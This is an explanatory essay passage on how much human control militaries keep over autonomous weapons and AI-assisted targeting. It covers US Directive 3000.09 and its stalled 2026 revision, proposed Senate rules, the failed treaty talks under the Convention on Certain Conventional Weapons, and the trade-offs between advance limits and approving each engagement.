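Militaries may be able to make more time for human review than the pace of the Iran campaign suggests. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 333 hours, which 28 people could cover in one 12-hour shift. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Adding 28 reviewers would offset only a small part of that reduction in staff. According to Bloomberg's sources, Central Command's team for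 preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site.

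## Which decisions must stay with people, and what current rules require

A reviewer at Central Command could have stopped the Minab strike only near the end of a long series of human decisions. Other people had already chosen what the software would do and how staff would use it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes how Australia treats control of autonomous weapons as a series of such decisions. The series starts with the laws and values that constrain a design, continues through testing, strategic guidance and government approval to deploy, and ends with the orders for a particular operation.

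### What people can correct at each stage

Suppose a navy plans to guard a harbour with an uncrewed boat that fires on small craft packed with explosives. Fishing boats use the same water.

| Stage | What people can correct | What they can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training material | Gaps that would affect every mission, such as too few examples of fishing boats | Anything that changes after training |
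| Setting the objective and limits | A bad balance between protecting ships and protecting fishermen | The system's mistakes about which boat is which |
| Approving the system | A design that makes too many errors in tests | Its use in places unlike the test range |
| Authorising a mission | Sending it out on the night the fishing fleet returns | Events after it leaves |
| Approving an engagement | A mistake about one boat, if the operator has the time and information to notice it | The gap in training that caused the mistake |
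| Stopping it | Further harm from an error that somebody has noticed | The first shot, or anything that happens after the radio link fails |
| Reviewing it afterwards | The next version, and the next set of orders | Harm already done, or errors that left no record |

People at the early stages have time and advisers, and their choices affect every mission, but they know nothing about tonight's conditions. An operator knows much more about those conditions but has far less time to decide. Good work at one stage therefore doesn't make up for neglect at another. Rejecting a doubtful target doesn't supply the missing examples of fishing boats, so the same doubt will arise tomorrow. And even perfect examples can't show that the fleet is coming home early because of a storm.

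The case for keeping decisions with people is strongest for the system's objective and limits. How much danger to fishermen a navy should accept to protect its ships is, like proportionality, a question of values that more data can't settle, and somebody has to answer to the fishermen's families. People should also approve the system and authorise the mission, because software can detect some unfamiliar situations, but not yet reliably enough to decide whether it should be sent. A system trained on few examples of fishing boats, for instance, may fail to detect that it is unfit for a harbour full of them.

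There is less reason to reserve the decision to stop for people, because a boat that breaks off by itself when something looks wrong is safer than one that waits for an order, provided that an operator can stop it too. The hardest question is whether a person must approve each engagement.

### What the American directive requires

US policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons, which would be pointless if every attack needed such approval. A commander can satisfy the standard by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague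 because the right level of judgement varies with the setting.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon may attack only individual targets or a specific group that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank doesn't.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Among other things, the officials must check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or request operator input. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including those that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

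The Pentagon has described its policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official said that, under the directive, the military has always kept a person "in the loop" when it uses autonomous systems. The directive does not require this. The statement may describe current practice, since Just Security said it knew of no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack. However, the military could change that practice more easily than if a rule required it.

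### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. It was part of a wider push for the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks, especially as one stated aim was to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He feared that hastily fielded weapons would kill American troops, allies or local civilians. He added that an enemy might trick such a weapon into causing an incident so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace. One of his six questions was whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any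 staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the automation bias experiments with Kahn, also oversaw the directive's last update as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust seems reasonable for failures that would endanger the military's own troops, but less so for those that would mostly harm foreign civilians. Horowitz still wants Congress to put the central role of people into law.

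The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning much of it into law. According to Liang, the committee's defence bill, finished on 10 June, repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. These records would help most with reviews, which are hard to do well without knowing why a system fired.

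The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not using it in nuclear targeting. It wouldn't require approval of each engagement by other weapons. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill on 3 December, as The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), so the provisions could still change.

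The Pentagon has already revised a different document, its targeting doctrine, according to a June Bloomberg report. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, says the new text gives AI a more important role in choosing targets in future. Its headline makes the stronger claim that the Pentagon will entrust the choice to AI. This second-hand account gives too little detail to establish that people would lose the final decision. But the change could matter more than a new directive, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

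### What the Red Cross and other governments want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. It does not ask for a person to approve every shot.

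Britain's stated policy is closer to the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. In 2024, the government told a House of Lords committee that existing law was sufficient and it didn't support a new treaty.

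| Position | Must a person approve each engagement? | May autonomous weapons target people? | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | No | Yes, after senior review | Pentagon policy, which officials can waive |
| Senate committee's bill | No | Not ruled out | US law, if Congress passes it |
| UK | Not always | Not ruled out | Existing law |
| ICRC | No, if strict limits apply | No | Binding treaty |

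The parties therefore disagree more about whether a machine may ever target people, and whether the rules should bind unwilling governments, than about human approval of each engagement.

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting possible terms. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross jointly renewed their call for binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

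The convention's review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold openly favours a treaty and was describing closed talks, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

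Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block such an instrument. ICRC (2026) regretted the result. A few days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

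Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. The ICRC prefers to cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before those weapons had spread. But autonomous weapons are already spreading, and armies find them much more useful than blinding lasers, which weakens the precedent.

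The United States and China have gone a little further in speech than in writing. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

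Even in writing, "involved" could mean approving every strike or signing one order a month earlier. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment, which the White House included in its written account of the meeting, is much clearer about which decision it covers.

### Deciding before the operation

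If people control a system mainly through limits set beforehand, someone has to decide what those limits should be. Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, a document in which a commander authorises what a system may do during a period when nobody can supervise it. The period might be too short for human thought, as in defence against a cyberattack, or so long and dull that an operator would stop paying attention, as on a voyage across an ocean.

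The model comes from advance care directives in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander would likewise make the difficult choices while there was still time to think, and would remain responsible for the results.

Before signing, the commander would rehearse the operation in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow the simulation down to examine each decision of a fast system, and speed it up to follow a slow one through weeks of cruising. The finished document would describe the system, the conditions it suits and the missions it may carry out. It would record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, the applicable law, and which failures are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the commander's. It would also cover safety procedures, what to do with a damaged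 machine, and what records the system must keep.

Devitt adds that a commander who received only the facts that suited somebody's agenda can't take full responsibility, just as a patient's directive carries less weight if doctors misled the patient. A signature alone would therefore be weak evidence that the commander is fully responsible.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent has a weakness. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses rarely develop in the way patients imagined. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't depart from what the commander authorised. This is reassuring when the directive is right, but an obedient machine may not notice that the situation differs from the one the commander had in mind, whereas a doctor reading a patient's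 old directive can.

How well such a directive copes with surprises depends on what it contains. Limits on area, time and number of shots work even when nobody foresaw the problem. If the patrol boat may fire only twice before it needs new permission, it can't sink ten fishing boats, whatever caused the mistake. Time limits matter because facts go out of date. Suppose, with an invented figure, that there is a 5% chance in any hour that fishing boats enter an area that was clear when the commander signed. The chance that they have done so is 5% after one hour, but after twelve hours it is

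1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Instructions tied to particular scenarios are more fragile. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible if they hit something else. A directive to return if they can't find the formation would settle this case, because the drones could detect that the situation no longer matched the plan.

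The worst surprises look like situations the commander planned for. Devitt imagines a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence, when the object is really a set of cardboard wheels placed there as a decoy. The directive permits attacks on trucks, so the system attacks. An instruction to stop in unfamiliar situations wouldn't help, because the system wouldn't classify this one as unfamiliar. Only independent information could reveal the mistake, either from another sensor or from a person with knowledge the system lacks.

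A directive can also leave out a duty. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret patrol should reveal its position to help a sinking boat full of civilians, to show that commanders must also take responsibility for what a system doesn't do. A planning team might well think of that case, but it will miss others, and its members would have to accept responsibility for those omissions too.

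### Approving each engagement or setting limits

A person who must approve each engagement can notice something unexpected, such as a net hanging over the side of a supposed attack boat. If a faulty rule leads the system to misidentify fifty boats, that person may become suspicious after the first few, whereas a system working within broad limits could attack all fifty. Requiring approval also makes it clear who made each decision.

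These benefits depend on the operator having enough time, and a ship under missile attack has very little. A missile flying just above the waves may come into view about 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in 100 seconds. If ten arrive together, one officer has ten seconds for each, even if the ship's defences need no time to work. At three times the speed, the officer has about three seconds for each. Horowitz and Kahn gave people who were not under attack seven or ten seconds to classify a single aircraft. An officer who had to approve each shot would either approve almost all of them or lose the ship.

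Limits set beforehand are clearly better in this case than requiring a person to approve every shot, which would add little judgement. The targets are fast objects coming towards a ship, often over open water, and the captain can decide in advance which directions and speeds count as a threat. A person should still supervise the system and be able to stop it.

The shooting down of a British Tornado by a Patriot in 2003 shows that such limits need as much care as the decision to fire. The British inquiry also found that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they were based on many types of missile from around the world rather than the weapons Iraq was thought to have. The crew approved the engagement with only a minute to decide, but somebody with weeks to think about the criteria might have prevented it.

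The argument from speed applies much less to attacks, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. The intelligence on the school at Minab was years out of date, so another 20 minutes of checking would have done little harm. Where people might be in or near a target and the attack can wait, a person should approve it, with enough time and independent information to refuse.

Some attacks can't easily wait for a person to approve the target, because an enemy launcher may drive away within minutes or jamming may cut the link to the drone. Advocates of prior limits can fairly say that requiring approval would then mean giving up the attack. That is sometimes acceptable, particularly in a town, where the commander can't know who will be in the street when the drone arrives. It is harder to justify if the launcher stands alone in a desert and is about to fire on a city.

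Defence can also be hard to distinguish from attack. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and bases or uncrewed vehicles, provided they target only equipment. An uncrewed vehicle could be far inside enemy territory on its way to attack something. A weapon that destroys every radar and missile launcher threatening it would be defending the vehicle but also clearing a path for the attack.
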